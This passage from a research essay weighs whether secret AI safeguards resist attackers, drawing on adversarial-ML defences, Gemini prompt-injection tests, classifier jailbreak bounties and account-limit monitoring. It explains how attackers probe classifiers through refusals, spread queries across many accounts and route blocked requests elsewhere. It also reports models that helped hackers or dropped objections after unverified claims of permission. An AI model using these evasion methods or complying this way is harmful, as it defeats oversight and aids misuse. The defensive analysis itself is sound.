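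MagNet, a defence from 2017, relied partly on hidden parameters. Its designers argued that it would withstand an attacker who knew of the defence and had the main classifier's parameters but not those of the defensive models. They proposed picking one of those models at random to make them harder to learn. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested this by training their own versions of the hidden models and preparing attacks on those. The attacks beat the real defence 99% of the time on digits and 100% of the time on small colour photographs, though they had to change the images more than they would have without MagNet, by about 37% for digits and 50% for photographs. A year later, *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported that even an attacker unaware of MagNet could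 get past it with a different standard attack, which suggests that the choice of attack had mattered more than whether the parameters were hidden.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) attacked a set of layered safeguards for language models. They got past the safeguards 71% of the time when they could send requests to the safeguarded system, and 33% of the time when they could only prepare on a stand-in.

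*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) tested whether an attacker could predict if a particular adversarial example would fool a particular hidden model, and found this practically impossible without full knowledge of that model. It concluded that transfer is not much of a threat to real systems, because failed attacks have consequences. The finding is plausible, but the conclusion depends on how serious those consequences are. If each attack prepared on a surrogate has an independent 20% chance of working on the original, an attacker who can make only one attempt will probably fail, but one who can make ten has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Hiding a classifier should therefore help more if the developer also penalises failed attempts.

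### Giving a classifier a secret key

Safety classifiers lack a natural equivalent of a cryptographic key, but researchers have tried to add one. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposed publishing everything about an image classifier except a key that determines how it rearranges each image's pixels before classifying it. Each copy would have its own key, so every self-driving car, for example, would have a slightly different classifier.

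Taran and colleagues tested the idea with two standard attacks. On handwritten digits, the error rate under attack fell from 92–100% to 9–18%, while the error rate on unaltered images rose from 1% to at most 3%. These are good results, but neither attack was designed to account for the key. The researchers also excluded attackers who have the key, reasoning that every secure system needs a secret.

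AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, scrambled pixels within small blocks, because rearranging all the pixels destroys the local patterns that a classifier needs to recognise photographs. They also tried flipping or encrypting the pixels' values. They gave attackers the weights and the algorithm but not the secret key. Their best version, which used encryption, classified 91.48% of small photographs correctly under attack and 92.30% without an attack.

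Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found a way to attack keyed defences without learning the key. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) reduced the accuracy of the pixel-shuffling version of AprilPyone and Kiya's defence to 0%. (The 91% figure is for the encryption version.) Reading an encrypted message requires the key, but the attacker here only needs to find an image that the classifier gets wrong, which doesn't require reproducing the keyed step.

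Rusu and colleagues also built their own keyed defence, with a 64-bit key. Their tests show that such a key falls far short of a cryptographic one, because a wrong key still partly works, whereas a wrong key to a good cipher reveals nothing. With the right key, the classifier labelled 93% of photographs correctly. With 100,000 random wrong keys, it averaged about 30% and reached 57% with the best of them, compared with the 10% expected from guessing blindly among the ten categories.

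Rusu and colleagues' estimate of this defence's strength also fell as they tried harder to break it. The classifier kept 82% accuracy against attacks prepared on a single ordinary classifier, 37% against attacks from 23 different stand-ins combined, and 35% against their new attack. Under a different limit on how much the attacker could change the image, the figures were 86%, 68% and 61%. The key seemed to hinder attackers, but the researchers did not claim that the classifier was robust, and a better attack might reduce the figures further.

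A defender can also use several keys at once. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) acknowledged that attackers who only observe outputs don't need the key, and proposed having several models with different keys vote. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) then varied how many keys the attacker had. A random ensemble of four keyed models stayed accurate when no key or one key had leaked, whereas a model with a single key lost much of its accuracy once that key leaked. This is one of the few experiments to treat leakage as a matter of degree, but it used one attack on one set of images, and the defense's designers ran it themselves.

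Other defences keep changing, much as Swire suggested that the owner of a pit should dig a new one every night. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested several defences that switch between models or retrain them to detect malicious software for Android and Windows. Attackers who didn't know that the defence was changing still evaded it at high rates. Rashid and Such could also often work out that a system used a changing defence, and sometimes recovered important settings.

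One of their results makes it harder to rank attackers by how much they know. They gave one attacker the defence's training data and let another see only its replies, and the second sometimes did better, in some cases after submitting 100 or fewer samples. A surrogate built from replies imitates the deployed system's behaviour, including how it combines its models, while one built from training data imitates only what went into the system. A developer that guards its training data closely but answers every request may therefore be protecting the information that is less useful to an attacker.

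### Google's tests of Gemini

Language model researchers have repeated some of the history of image recognition. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

Google DeepMind ran a comparison closer to the ideal design on its own models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI assistant will read, such as a calendar entry, to make it act against its user. In misuse, the user is the attacker, but the same method could test misuse safeguards. They tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, one at a time, against three automated attacks. They first prepared the attacks on the undefended model,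 then prepared new ones with the defence in place. The table shows the highest success rate among the three attacks.

| Defence | Prepared without the defence | Prepared against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks added to the prompt | 68% | 98% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 75% | 82% |
| Rewording of untrusted text | 77% | 95% |
| Warning placed after untrusted text | 6% | 11% |
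| Filter for improbable wording | 99.8% | 75% |
| Model reviews the exchange itself | 44% | 66% |
| Classifier that reads the untrusted text and the response | 68% | 15% |
| Classifier that reads only the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3% |

Shi and colleagues count 24 pairs of attack and defence. In 16 of them, the attack prepared against the defence did at least as well as the older attack. In the other eight it did worse, and they suspect a form of gradient masking, in which the defence gave the attack program poor feedback. If a sensible attacker would keep the older attack in those cases, preparing against the defence adds nothing for two of the defences in the table and between 3 and 31 percentage points for the other six. The average across all eight defences is about 11 points.

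That average probably understates the advantage. For both columns, Shi and colleagues chose the attack text that worked best against the defended model, so even the supposedly uninformed attacker benefited from some feedback. But hiding the design would remove only the part of the advantage that attackers get from reading about the defence and can't get by trying it. The attack programs gained much of their advantage by practising on the defended system, and anyone with an account can practise on a deployed system.

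The classifier in the last row did well whether or not the attacker had prepared for it. It never reads the untrusted text, so the attacker can't address it directly. A developer could probably publish this design with little loss of security. Misuse safeguards can rarely avoid reading the attacker's text, because the attacker writes the request.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of these attacks. A set of 1,799 prompts built to attack Gemini 2.0 had succeeded 92% of the time against that model, but succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The strongest new attack prepared against Gemini 2.5 succeeded 94.6% of the time, while other new attacks succeeded between 0% and 60% of the time. The 18% and the 94.6% aren't directly comparable, because the first is an average over many situations and the second is the best attack's result in a single situation. Shi and colleagues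 write that without the new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the strongest attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%.

These tests covered the model and the added defences, but not the rate limits or monitoring that a developer can apply to real accounts. They show what an attacker could achieve with unrestricted practice, which most attackers on a commercial service would not get.

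### Separating knowledge from method

In nearly all these studies, the better-informed attacker also uses a different method, more computing time or more skilled people. When the success rate rises from near zero to 90%, some of the increase comes from knowing the defence and some from these other advantages. The second MagNet result shows that their effect can be large, since changing the attack was enough without any knowledge of the defence. Attributing the whole increase to knowledge would therefore overestimate how much secrecy protects.

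A cleaner experiment would randomly assign attackers to two groups. Everyone would get the same model, tools and time, and one group would also get a written description of the model's safeguards. Any systematic difference in results would then come from the description, which is what a developer decides whether to publish. Almost no published study does this, although it wouldn't require a huge number of participants. If disclosure doubled the share of attackers who succeed from 20% to 40%, about 80 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

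Such an experiment should also record how long each attacker takes. Suppose everyone succeeds eventually, but those with the description need 10 hours on average and those without it need 40. A comparison of final success rates would show no benefit from secrecy, even though secrecy delayed the average attacker by 30 hours.

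## Learning a hidden safeguard from its refusals and errors

Even attackers who have never read a description of a safeguard learn something about it each time the model answers or refuses a request. The safeguard blocks some requests and allows others, and the sender can see which. The developer can limit how much each reply reveals and how many replies one person gets, but it can't keep the safeguard completely secret while the public can use the model.

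### What a reply can reveal

| Signal | What an attacker can learn | Why honest users want it |
|---|---|---|
| Block or answer | Which side of the boundary the request fell on | They know whether to rephrase or go elsewhere |
| Stated reason | Which policy applied | They can clear up a misunderstanding |
| Name of the model that answered | Whether a fallback took over | They know how far to trust the answer |
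| Error code | That a safeguard, and not a fault, stopped the request | Their software can handle the two differently |
| Delay | That the request may have attracted an extra check | They have little use for it |
| Action against the account | That some recent requests looked suspicious | They can appeal |

Developers choose how many of these signals to send. The refusals that Anthropic introduced with its Claude 4 models came without an explanation, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* told programmers to write their own message for users. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal now usually names one of five policy areas, such as cybersecurity or biology, and includes a short explanation. If another model answers instead, the reply names that model.

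Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* notes that the category also distinguishes a classifier's block from a refusal by the model itself. This helps programmers fix their applications, but it weakens the protection that comes from layering safeguards. A thief facing a lock with two dials of 100 positions each may have to try all 10,000 combinations, but if the lock clicks whenever the first dial is right, 200 tries are enough. Similarly, a reply that shows which safeguard stopped a request lets an attacker work on one safeguard at a time.

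Slow replies can unintentionally reveal information about a safeguard. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns that extra automated checks on some of these requests can delay replies. A slow answer may therefore mean that the request was close to being blocked, though busy servers also cause delays. *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, describes how a user of OpenAI's coding tool noticed one afternoon in February 2026 that replies had become slower and felt different. The user turned on the logs and found that an older model, GPT-5.2, was answering. By April, Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) listed two signs of this rerouting, a notice in the product and the model's name in the log.

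A refusal can also reveal something about the material in the request. The security company CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (October 2026) describes "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery", in which defenders treat a model's guardrails as a sign of problems they can act on. If a model refuses to work on a piece of code, the code may contain a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

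A block is a useful but weak hint that a file has a serious flaw. Suppose 1% of files have such a flaw, and the classifier blocks half of the requests about those files and 5% of the requests about sound ones. A block then raises the chance of a flaw from 1% to about 9%. That is enough to decide which files to inspect first, but an attacker with a copy of the same code gets the same hint. Removing the stated reason for the block wouldn't help much, because the block itself is the hint.

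### How much one answer is worth

An answer with two possible outcomes gives at most one bit of information, enough to halve a list of possibilities. If an attacker knows that a hidden rule is one of a million candidates, they need at least 20 such answers to be sure of identifying it. Nineteen answers can distinguish at most 524,288 rules, while 20 can distinguish up to 1,048,576.

An attacker can get down to 20 requests only if about half of the remaining candidates would block each one. If nearly every request gets the same response, the attacker learns much less from each. When the rarer response has a 1% chance, a response provides about 0.08 bits on average, and the minimum rises to about 250 requests.

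More detailed replies lower the minimum number needed. Each reply can be an ordinary answer, a refusal in one of Anthropic's five named categories, or a refusal without a category. With these seven possible outcomes, eight replies could in principle be enough. In practice the category probably adds little information, because someone who asks about malware already expects any refusal to come from the cybersecurity classifier.

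A classifier with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to describe, so an attacker would need at least 16 million yes-or-no answers to recover an arbitrary set of weights exactly. But to misuse the model, the attacker needs only a harmful request that gets through and still serves its purpose.

### How many queries a spam filter withstands

Lowd and Meek (2005) built a theory around this smaller goal in *Adversarial Learning*. Their attacker starts from an ideal message, such as the email that would sell the most. Every change makes the message less valuable to the attacker; an advertisement that avoids the product's name, for example, sells less. The attacker looks for a message that passes the filter while losing nearly as little value as possible. A type of filter counts as easy to defeat if the number of queries the attacker needs grows only polynomially with the number of features,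 instead of, say, doubling with each extra feature.

Many spam filters of the time were linear, meaning they added up weights for the words in a message and blocked it if the total exceeded a threshold. Lowd and Meek prove that an attacker can defeat linear filters with a polynomial number of queries. If the features are continuous quantities, the attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that gets a message through. If each word is either present or absent and every change counts equally, the attacker can always find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker can do this without working out the filter's rule. Even determining whether a particular word affects such a filter is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every filter.

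Some hidden rules are hard to learn from refusals. Lowd and Meek consider a filter that blocks every possible message except two, and an attacker who knows only the one less useful to them. Each failed guess eliminates a single message, and with 30 yes-or-no features there are over a billion messages to try. But this filter would be useless for email because it blocks nearly everything honest people write. A filter that passes most honest messages also gives attackers far more ways to get past it.

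Lowd and Meek then simulated attacks on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. The attacker could change words in a spam message and saw only whether each version got through. They ran each combination of filter and word list 1,000 times.

| Queries the attacker needed | 23,000 dictionary words | 1,000 common words | 1,000 random words |
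|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes filter, median | 261,000 | 25,000 | 23,000 |
| Naive Bayes filter, most | 6,472,000 | 656,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy filter, median | 119,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Maximum entropy filter, most | 646,000 | 95,000 | 78,000 |

These figures leave out the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a useful starting point. In more than half of the remaining runs, the disguise took at most 17% more changes than the minimum.

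A shorter word list cut the number of queries to about a tenth, even when its words were chosen at random, so the attacker didn't need to know which words mattered most. The disguise required only somewhat more changed words, with a median of 31 instead of 23 against the naive Bayes filter and 12 instead of 10 against the other. Lowd and Meek hadn't designed their method to save queries, and they expected that attackers who knew more about spam could manage with significantly fewer.

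A modern safety classifier judges whole passages instead of adding up words, so these counts don't carry over to it. But an automated attack found universal jailbreaks against safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI using only whether the classifier had flagged each request, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026). The institute used accounts exempt from bans, and it expects that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. In 2025, other researchers reported that they could train surrogates of commercial guardrails using only their replies.

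### The airline-screening argument

An attacker can also probe a safeguard by finding out who or what it lets through, without learning how it decides. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed CAPS, a system that compared passengers' ticket-buying records with a secret profile and selected a small percentage of passengers for a closer search. The government kept the details secret because it believed that criminals who knew them could easily defeat the system.

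Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, pointed out that airline passengers selected for extra screening knew they had been selected, because staff unpacked their bags, questioned them or sent them to a separate line. A terrorist group could therefore send its members on harmless flights, then assign the real attack to a member the system had never selected.

Suppose a fixed profile flags each member of a group with probability 0.6 and always treats a given person the same way. A lone attacker passes with probability 0.4. If five members are flagged independently, the chance that all of them are flagged is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so there is a 92% chance that at least one is never flagged. The group can find such a member by sending everyone on one harmless trip. Five people with similar records, however, might all match the profile. If staff instead choose 60% of passengers at random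 each day, everyone has a 60% chance of being searched on each trip, whether or not they passed before.

Chakrabarti and Strauss used less generous figures. They assumed that an airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly, that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time, and that the ordinary check catches one 25% of the time. If staff choose all 8% at random, they catch

0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29%

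of attackers. Under CAPS, staff choose 2% at random and the profile chooses the other 6%. If the profile flags an attacker with probability c, staff catch

0.75 × 0.02 + 0.75c + 0.25 × (0.98 − c) = 26% + 0.5c

The profile therefore does better than random selection only when c is above 6%. An attacker who has passed unflagged often enough brings c close to zero and the total down to 26%.

One unflagged trip doesn't show that a passenger will pass again under CAPS, because the system ranks each passenger against the others on the same flight. Someone with a middling score may pass one day and be flagged the next. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's simulations, the profile did worse than random selection once a group required four unflagged trips before an attack, and it was no help once the group required six. They had to guess how CAPS scores were distributed, but changing the guesses made little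 difference to the results.

They conclude that any such profile must be less secure than random selection, but their formula doesn't support so strong a claim. If the profile flags 60% of the attackers who haven't probed it, staff catch 56% of them, almost twice as many as under random selection. Among attackers who have probed it thoroughly, staff catch only three percentage points fewer than under random selection. With these numbers, the profile catches more attackers overall unless more than 90% of them probe first. But the attackers it misses are the patient and organised ones, who may well do the most harm.

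A safety classifier with fixed weights is like the fixed profile. An attacker can test different wordings as the group tested different members, and each test costs far less than an airline ticket. Chakrabarti and Strauss recommended improving the ordinary check given to every passenger. Raising that check's success rate from 25% to 40% would raise the random system's overall rate from 29% to about 43%, and probing would not undo the gain. The closest equivalent in an AI model is probably better training to refuse, since it applies to every request.

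### Auditors use the same signals

*Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for working out what a text classifier's label means when the classifier has no documentation and returns only a label for each sentence. An outside investigator in this position can see much the same as an attacker can. The method builds up a set of sentences that the classifier labels consistently, and favours sets that cover a wide range of meanings.

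Du and colleagues tried this on classifiers for emotion, sentiment, spam and jailbreaks, and on an undocumented one from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. On average, the classifiers gave about 92% of the sentences the intended label. The results also revealed mismatches between what a classifier supposedly detected and what it had learned, the sort of fault an auditor of a safety classifier would look for.

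The sentences could score 92% by covering typical examples and still miss unusual cases at the edge of what the label catches, where wrongful blocks are most likely. The score therefore doesn't measure how much of what the label catches is covered by the sentences. To find the unusual cases, an auditor has to send many borderline requests, which looks a lot like an attack to the developer.

### What the defences cost

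The simplest defence is to give a vaguer reply, but the attacker still sees the block. In the million-rule example, removing the categories raises the minimum number of replies an attacker needs from 8 to 20. Honest users probably lose more than attackers do, because they need the reason for a block to clarify their request. An auditor can still count wrongful blocks but can't tell which classifier caused them. Using the same wording and delay for every block would stop attackers from telling when they have got past one classifier but not another, but it would make some replies slower.

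A developer could weaken answers without telling anyone, as with Anthropic's invisible safeguard, but this may not stay secret for long. One user discovered OpenAI's rerouting within hours.

Randomly reversing some of a classifier's decisions protects the safeguard too little to justify the errors it adds. If the classifier reverses one decision in ten at random, each reply carries at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum number of replies an attacker needs in the million-rule example rises from 20 to 38. But the classifier also blocks a tenth of the harmless requests it would have passed and passes a tenth of the harmful ones it would have blocked.

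Confining the randomness to requests near the threshold would sacrifice less accuracy, since the classifier is least reliable there. Honest users would still see the same question answered one day and refused the next, and auditors would have to repeat every test to estimate the probability of refusal. Lowd and Meek left open how much a noisy filter slows an attacker. Random selection works better at airports because it determines who gets a closer search, not who may fly. AI providers can similarly select conversations at random for reviewers to read.

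Limits on each account reduce the number of replies an attacker can collect instead of changing what the replies contain. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how OpenAI applies such limits in stages for GPT-5. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue for a set period, usually seven days, it ends the customer's access to the model. A business that serves many people can label each person's requests with a separate identifier. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that OpenAI may then suspend only the person responsible, whereas without identifiers the whole organisation may lose access. OpenAI also asks these businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, because otherwise the blocks achieve little.

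Honest specialists can reach such limits before attackers do. Suppose a developer allows 20 flags per account each week. A programmer who sends 2,000 requests a week, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, gets two flags. A security researcher's work looks more suspicious, so the rate might be 2%, and the same number of requests would lead to 40 flags and a suspension. A group that needs 10,000 flagged requests can spread them over 1,000 accounts, so that each gets only ten flags.

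Existing limits already cause this kind of trouble. Vaughan cites dozens of reports of false positives from users of OpenAI's coding tool, where repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute every request from the account. For some models, OpenAI may also temporarily run extra checks on all of an account's requests, including those unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, but not for those blocked under cybersecurity, which isn't among the categories where it measures few false positives.

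Account limits hinder auditors more than anyone except attackers, because auditors also send many borderline requests. Auditors therefore need exemptions from the developer, which lets it decide who may test its safeguards.

**Delayed enforcement** hides the safeguard's decisions on individual requests. If an attacker sends 500 requests and loses the account a week later, the ban shows only that something among the 500 looked suspicious. Immediate blocking would have revealed the decision on each request. The drawback of waiting is that the model answers the harmful requests in the meantime. An honest user who loses an account this way can't tell which conversation caused it and so has little to put in an appeal. Auditors can't count errors unless the developer opens its records. OpenAI instead sends warning emails, which alert attackers but give honest customers time to fix the problem.

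UK AISI recommends batch-level monitoring because its attack was hard to stop with defences that check one interaction at a time. Even a much better classifier still reveals whether each probe was blocked. But someone searching for a gap tends to produce a pattern across requests, such as many similar attempts with an unusual share of them blocked.

An attacker learns the most from a request that has an even chance of being blocked, so an efficient attacker gets blocked about half the time, while an ordinary user might get blocked once in a thousand requests. An attacker who keeps the share of blocks down to 1% needs about 12 times as many requests to learn the same amount, measured in bits. A monitor should therefore track the total number of requests as well as the number of blocks.

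It also has to work across accounts. The median attack on Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes filter with the full dictionary took 261,000 queries. Spread over 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic reported in its distillation case, that is about 11 queries each, too few to trigger a per-account limit.

Batch-level monitoring reduces honest users' privacy to some extent because it depends on stored conversations and on working out which accounts belong together. OpenAI applies the same account limits to customers who don't let it retain data, but it also adds blocks on individual requests, so they face interruptions that other customers avoid. Linking accounts also produces false positives. For example, forty students working through the same security exercise on a university network would send many similar requests, and a classifier might block a lot of them.

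Outside testers find this defence the hardest to measure. UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, so it could test how well the classifiers held up, but not how soon monitoring would have stopped an attacker with ordinary accounts. To find that out, a developer would have to leave the testers' accounts open to bans and publish how many requests they sent before it caught them.

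## How long deployed safeguards hold, and against whom

Testers have found a way past nearly every safeguard they have studied, so how long a safeguard holds is more informative than whether it does. They measure this by the total hours a group spent attacking, the hours the successful attacker needed, or the number of requests per jailbreak. The first two can differ by a factor of a hundred for similar safeguards.

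### Anthropic's classifier tests

The most detailed public record concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are input and output classifiers trained from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests with outside attackers. In the first, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours in two months trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that got detailed answers to all ten. Nobody found one, but this early version of the classifiers refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

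In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

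The test made things easier for the attackers in some ways. An automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have fixed them on a live service.

Anthropic had published the full design by the time the public test opened, so the five days show roughly how long that version lasted when attackers could read its design but couldn't access its weights. The early version, which people attacked before the paper came out, did better, but it also blocked far more requests, and the questions and participants were different. None of the tests described here compared secret and published versions of the same safeguard, so they can't show how much of any delay came from secrecy.

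Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four successive designs, again with eight questions about weapons.

| Design | Effort by paid testers | Universal jailbreaks they found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 requests | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 226,000 requests | One, after 100 hours |
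| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 requests | None |
| The same arrangement, with added checks on the model's internal activity | Over 1,700 hours | None |

The final design flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, so its strength didn't come from blocking legitimate users more often. The progress from row to row is less certain than it looks because the counts are small. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks of the first design and two of the second, counting any that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five questions. The second design did about twice as well per request, but if the two were equally weak, a result at least that favourable to the second would occur by chance about one time in four. The standard for a universal jailbreak may also have changed. In the first two rows, its answers had to be at least half as detailed as an unprotected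 model's, while for the last two, Cunningham and colleagues describe answers with similar detail to an unprotected model's.

The 27 hours in the first row and the 3,700 hours of the public test are for similar classifiers. The 3,700 hours include the time of everyone who failed, while the 27 hours are the time successful attackers reported spending. A developer should plan around the 27 hours, because other people's failures don't slow down the best attacker.

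A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. In the third row, the paid testers found none, but experts working outside the bounty succeeded with substantial effort and automated tools.

Even a successful jailbreak can make the model perform worse. One attack on the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. An attacker might tolerate that for a simple question, but it would matter a lot in a long project where errors accumulate. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that do less damage to the model's performance.

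### From ten minutes to thousands of hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures how long an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes on one leading model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

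The 40-fold difference is real progress, but the two times measure different kinds of work. The tester used a published jailbreak on the earlier model but had to invent an attack for the later one. The published jailbreak shortened the first test, and hiding the safeguard's design wouldn't have lengthened it. If a developer keeps its classifier secret but doesn't fix a known jailbreak, the secrecy may delay an attacker by only minutes.

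How long safeguards hold also varies within a single model. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model's safeguards held for about five hours against requests for biological misuse and 10 minutes against other harmful requests. Across providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The institute attributes these differences mainly to how much work each company put into its defences. In a public competition, models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

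Davies calls the time needed to break a safeguard a rough metric, and the measurements come from one skilled team whose methods keep improving. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer. Automation also complicates the measure, because attacks such as the institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking replace some of an expert's working time with computing and accounts.

Claude Fable 5 has the strongest published record. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing before launch, in a programme that included an outside bounty, produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours on testing. Nobody had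 reported a universal jailbreak by 30 June 2026, though Anthropic thinks someone probably will eventually.

Narrower successes came much sooner. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said that people had got past the model's restrictions on cyberattacks almost at once, while SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a jailbreak claim made shortly after the launch. Part of the disagreement is about which jailbreaks count, since Anthropic regards those reported by the end of June as minor because they worked only on requests that were ambiguous or probably harmless. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried four kinds of automated attack on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most but not all of them. This failure rate applies to a fixed set of requests,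 and it can't be used to estimate how long the safeguards would hold without knowing how fast attackers work.

Once a model is public, attackers could also match a thousand hours of testing quickly. In Anthropic's 2025 test, participants put in about 530 hours a day, so they would have reached 1,000 hours in two days. Finding nothing in 1,700 hours is also compatible with a fairly high rate of discovery. If testers found one universal jailbreak per 570 hours on average, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,700. Real attackers probably work more slowly, because they have no prize to motivate them or grader to help them, and they risk losing their accounts. But there may be many more of them, and they can keep trying for longer than a week.

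### People who never study the defence

Many real offenders seem to put much less effort into getting past safeguards than red-teamers, who are paid to be adaptive. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, a security research group, analysed logs of what hackers had typed into AI coding tools. It found no sophisticated tricks for bypassing the models' safeguards. Most of the time the hacker claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied.

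One person with little programming knowledge, who appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic. The model supplied the basic tool before eventually objecting. In another case, the model objected to a plan to send bulk email to people who had never signed up, then withdrew the objection when the operator said, without evidence, that they were former users. A third hacker met a refusal, switched to an uncensored model and completed the work with it.

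The sample is probably not representative. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) notes that the hackers had exposed these logs by accident, so more careful hackers are likely to be missing. At least one group in the Talos logs had designed its whole system to avoid refusals. The logs also concern programming and computer security, where harmful and legitimate requests look alike, and they provide little evidence about the stricter classifiers for biology. Still, Google Cloud describes attackers posing as security experts to Gemini, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to careless hackers.

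Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 describes more persistent offenders, several of whom avoided the classifiers rather than defeating them. One operator ran an AI service for life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. After Claude's biology classifier blocked some customers' requests, the operator routed refused requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu ended up using only two of Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic doesn't say that these scientists intended harm. A producer of fake political news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, and a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from paying customers.

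None of these people needed to know how a classifier worked to decide to go elsewhere. They only needed to be refused, and keeping the design secret doesn't hide refusals. Whether the safeguard failed depends on where they went. The bird flu researcher got help from a weak model that Anthropic judged to be mostly clerical, which is close to the outcome the safeguard was meant to produce. The service operator's customers may have lost very little if the competitor's model was about as capable.

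In the nine months the report covers, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable 5 or the Mythos models apart from one case of illicit distillation. That is encouraging, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of those months, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

How much secrecy adds then depends on the mix of attackers. Take 100 offenders, of whom 80 make a plain claim of permission and succeed half the time. The other 20 study the defence, and succeed 30% of the time if its design is secret and 60% if it is public. (These are invented numbers, since nobody has measured the real ones.)

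| | Successes among the 80 | Successes among the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret design | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| Public design | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Public design, with claims of permission checked | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The third row shows the result if checking claims cuts the first group's success rate to 10%. That does far more good than secrecy, and a developer could do it while keeping the design secret. The comparison changes if each success by a skilled attacker is ten times as bad. Publishing the design then raises the total harm from 100 units to 160, and checking claims brings it down only to 128. Talos found that a hacker's existing skill largely determined what they could do with AI, so the smaller group deserves more weight than its size alone would justify.

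The 80 unskilled attackers can also copy any jailbreak that one of the 20 skilled attackers posts. Secrecy about the design may therefore hold back some of the unskilled attackers too, by delaying the first skilled one.

### A model of exposure time

Delay has a value that can be worked out roughly. Let F be the number of days attackers need to find a working jailbreak, and R the number of days the developer then needs to notice and repair it. If each repair sends attackers back to the beginning, the safeguard is closed for F days, open for R days, and so on. The share of time it is open is

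R/(F + R)

With F at 10 and R at 5, the share is 5/15, or 33%. A developer that doubles F by hiding its design cuts the share to 5/25, or 20%. Halving R instead, perhaps because outsiders who can read the design report faults sooner, also cuts it to 20% (2.5/12.5). Doubling F always has the same effect as halving R, because the share depends only on the ratio of F to R.

| | F (days) | R (days) | Share of time open | Openings per year |
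|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 33% | 24 |
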